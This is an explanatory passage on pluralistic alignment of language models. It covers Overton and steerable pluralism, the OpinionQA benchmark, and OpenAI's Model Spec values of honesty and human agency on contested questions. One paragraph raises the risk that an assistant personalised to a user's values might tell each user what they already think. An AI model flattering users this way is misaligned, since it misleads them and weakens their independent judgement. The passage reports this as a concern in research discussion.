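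Overton and steerable pluralism also require someone to set limits. For Overton pluralism, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a response that gives every view equal space can create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the assistant could state how much support each answer has. It could state this as a distribution, a task at which Grief-Albert and colleagues found post-trained models generally better. For steerable pluralism, developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can turn into stereotypes, as when post-trained models' answers doubled the differences between groups.

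Researchers have begun to train for these other targets. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses human feedback to train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts fitting a model to an individual user's values as a form of steerable pluralism. An assistant personalised this way might tell each user what they already think.

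OpinionQA, created by Santurkar and colleagues, has become a standard benchmark for distributional alignment. They cautioned that a higher score is not always better, because a model that represented human opinions perfectly might also reproduce human biases. They wanted developers to use their measures to find groups that a model misrepresents, not necessarily as "benchmarks that should be blindly optimized".

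OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a different aim from matching a population's opinions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that five values now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On a contested question, explaining the main positions and leaving the choice to the user fits these two values better than giving a randomly drawn opinion.

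This is close to OpenAI's earlier policy. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in an early version, which include assuming an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the 2026 version philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor, and criticised many of the new examples for avoiding the difficult cases.

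*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. OpenAI would then have to judge moral questions very broadly, and it says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Staff still have to decide what counts as an objective point of view, and raters' preferences can influence how a model applies that standard.

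OpenAI has also asked people from several countries, about a third of them in the United States, to judge different responses to prompts on which the ideal behaviour may be subjective, and compared their judgements with its own principles. These judgements give developers another human distribution they could train towards, that of opinions about how an assistant should respond. It can differ greatly from the distribution of opinions on the subject itself. For example, people who are evenly divided over whether the government should reduce income gaps might nearly all want an assistant to explain both sides.
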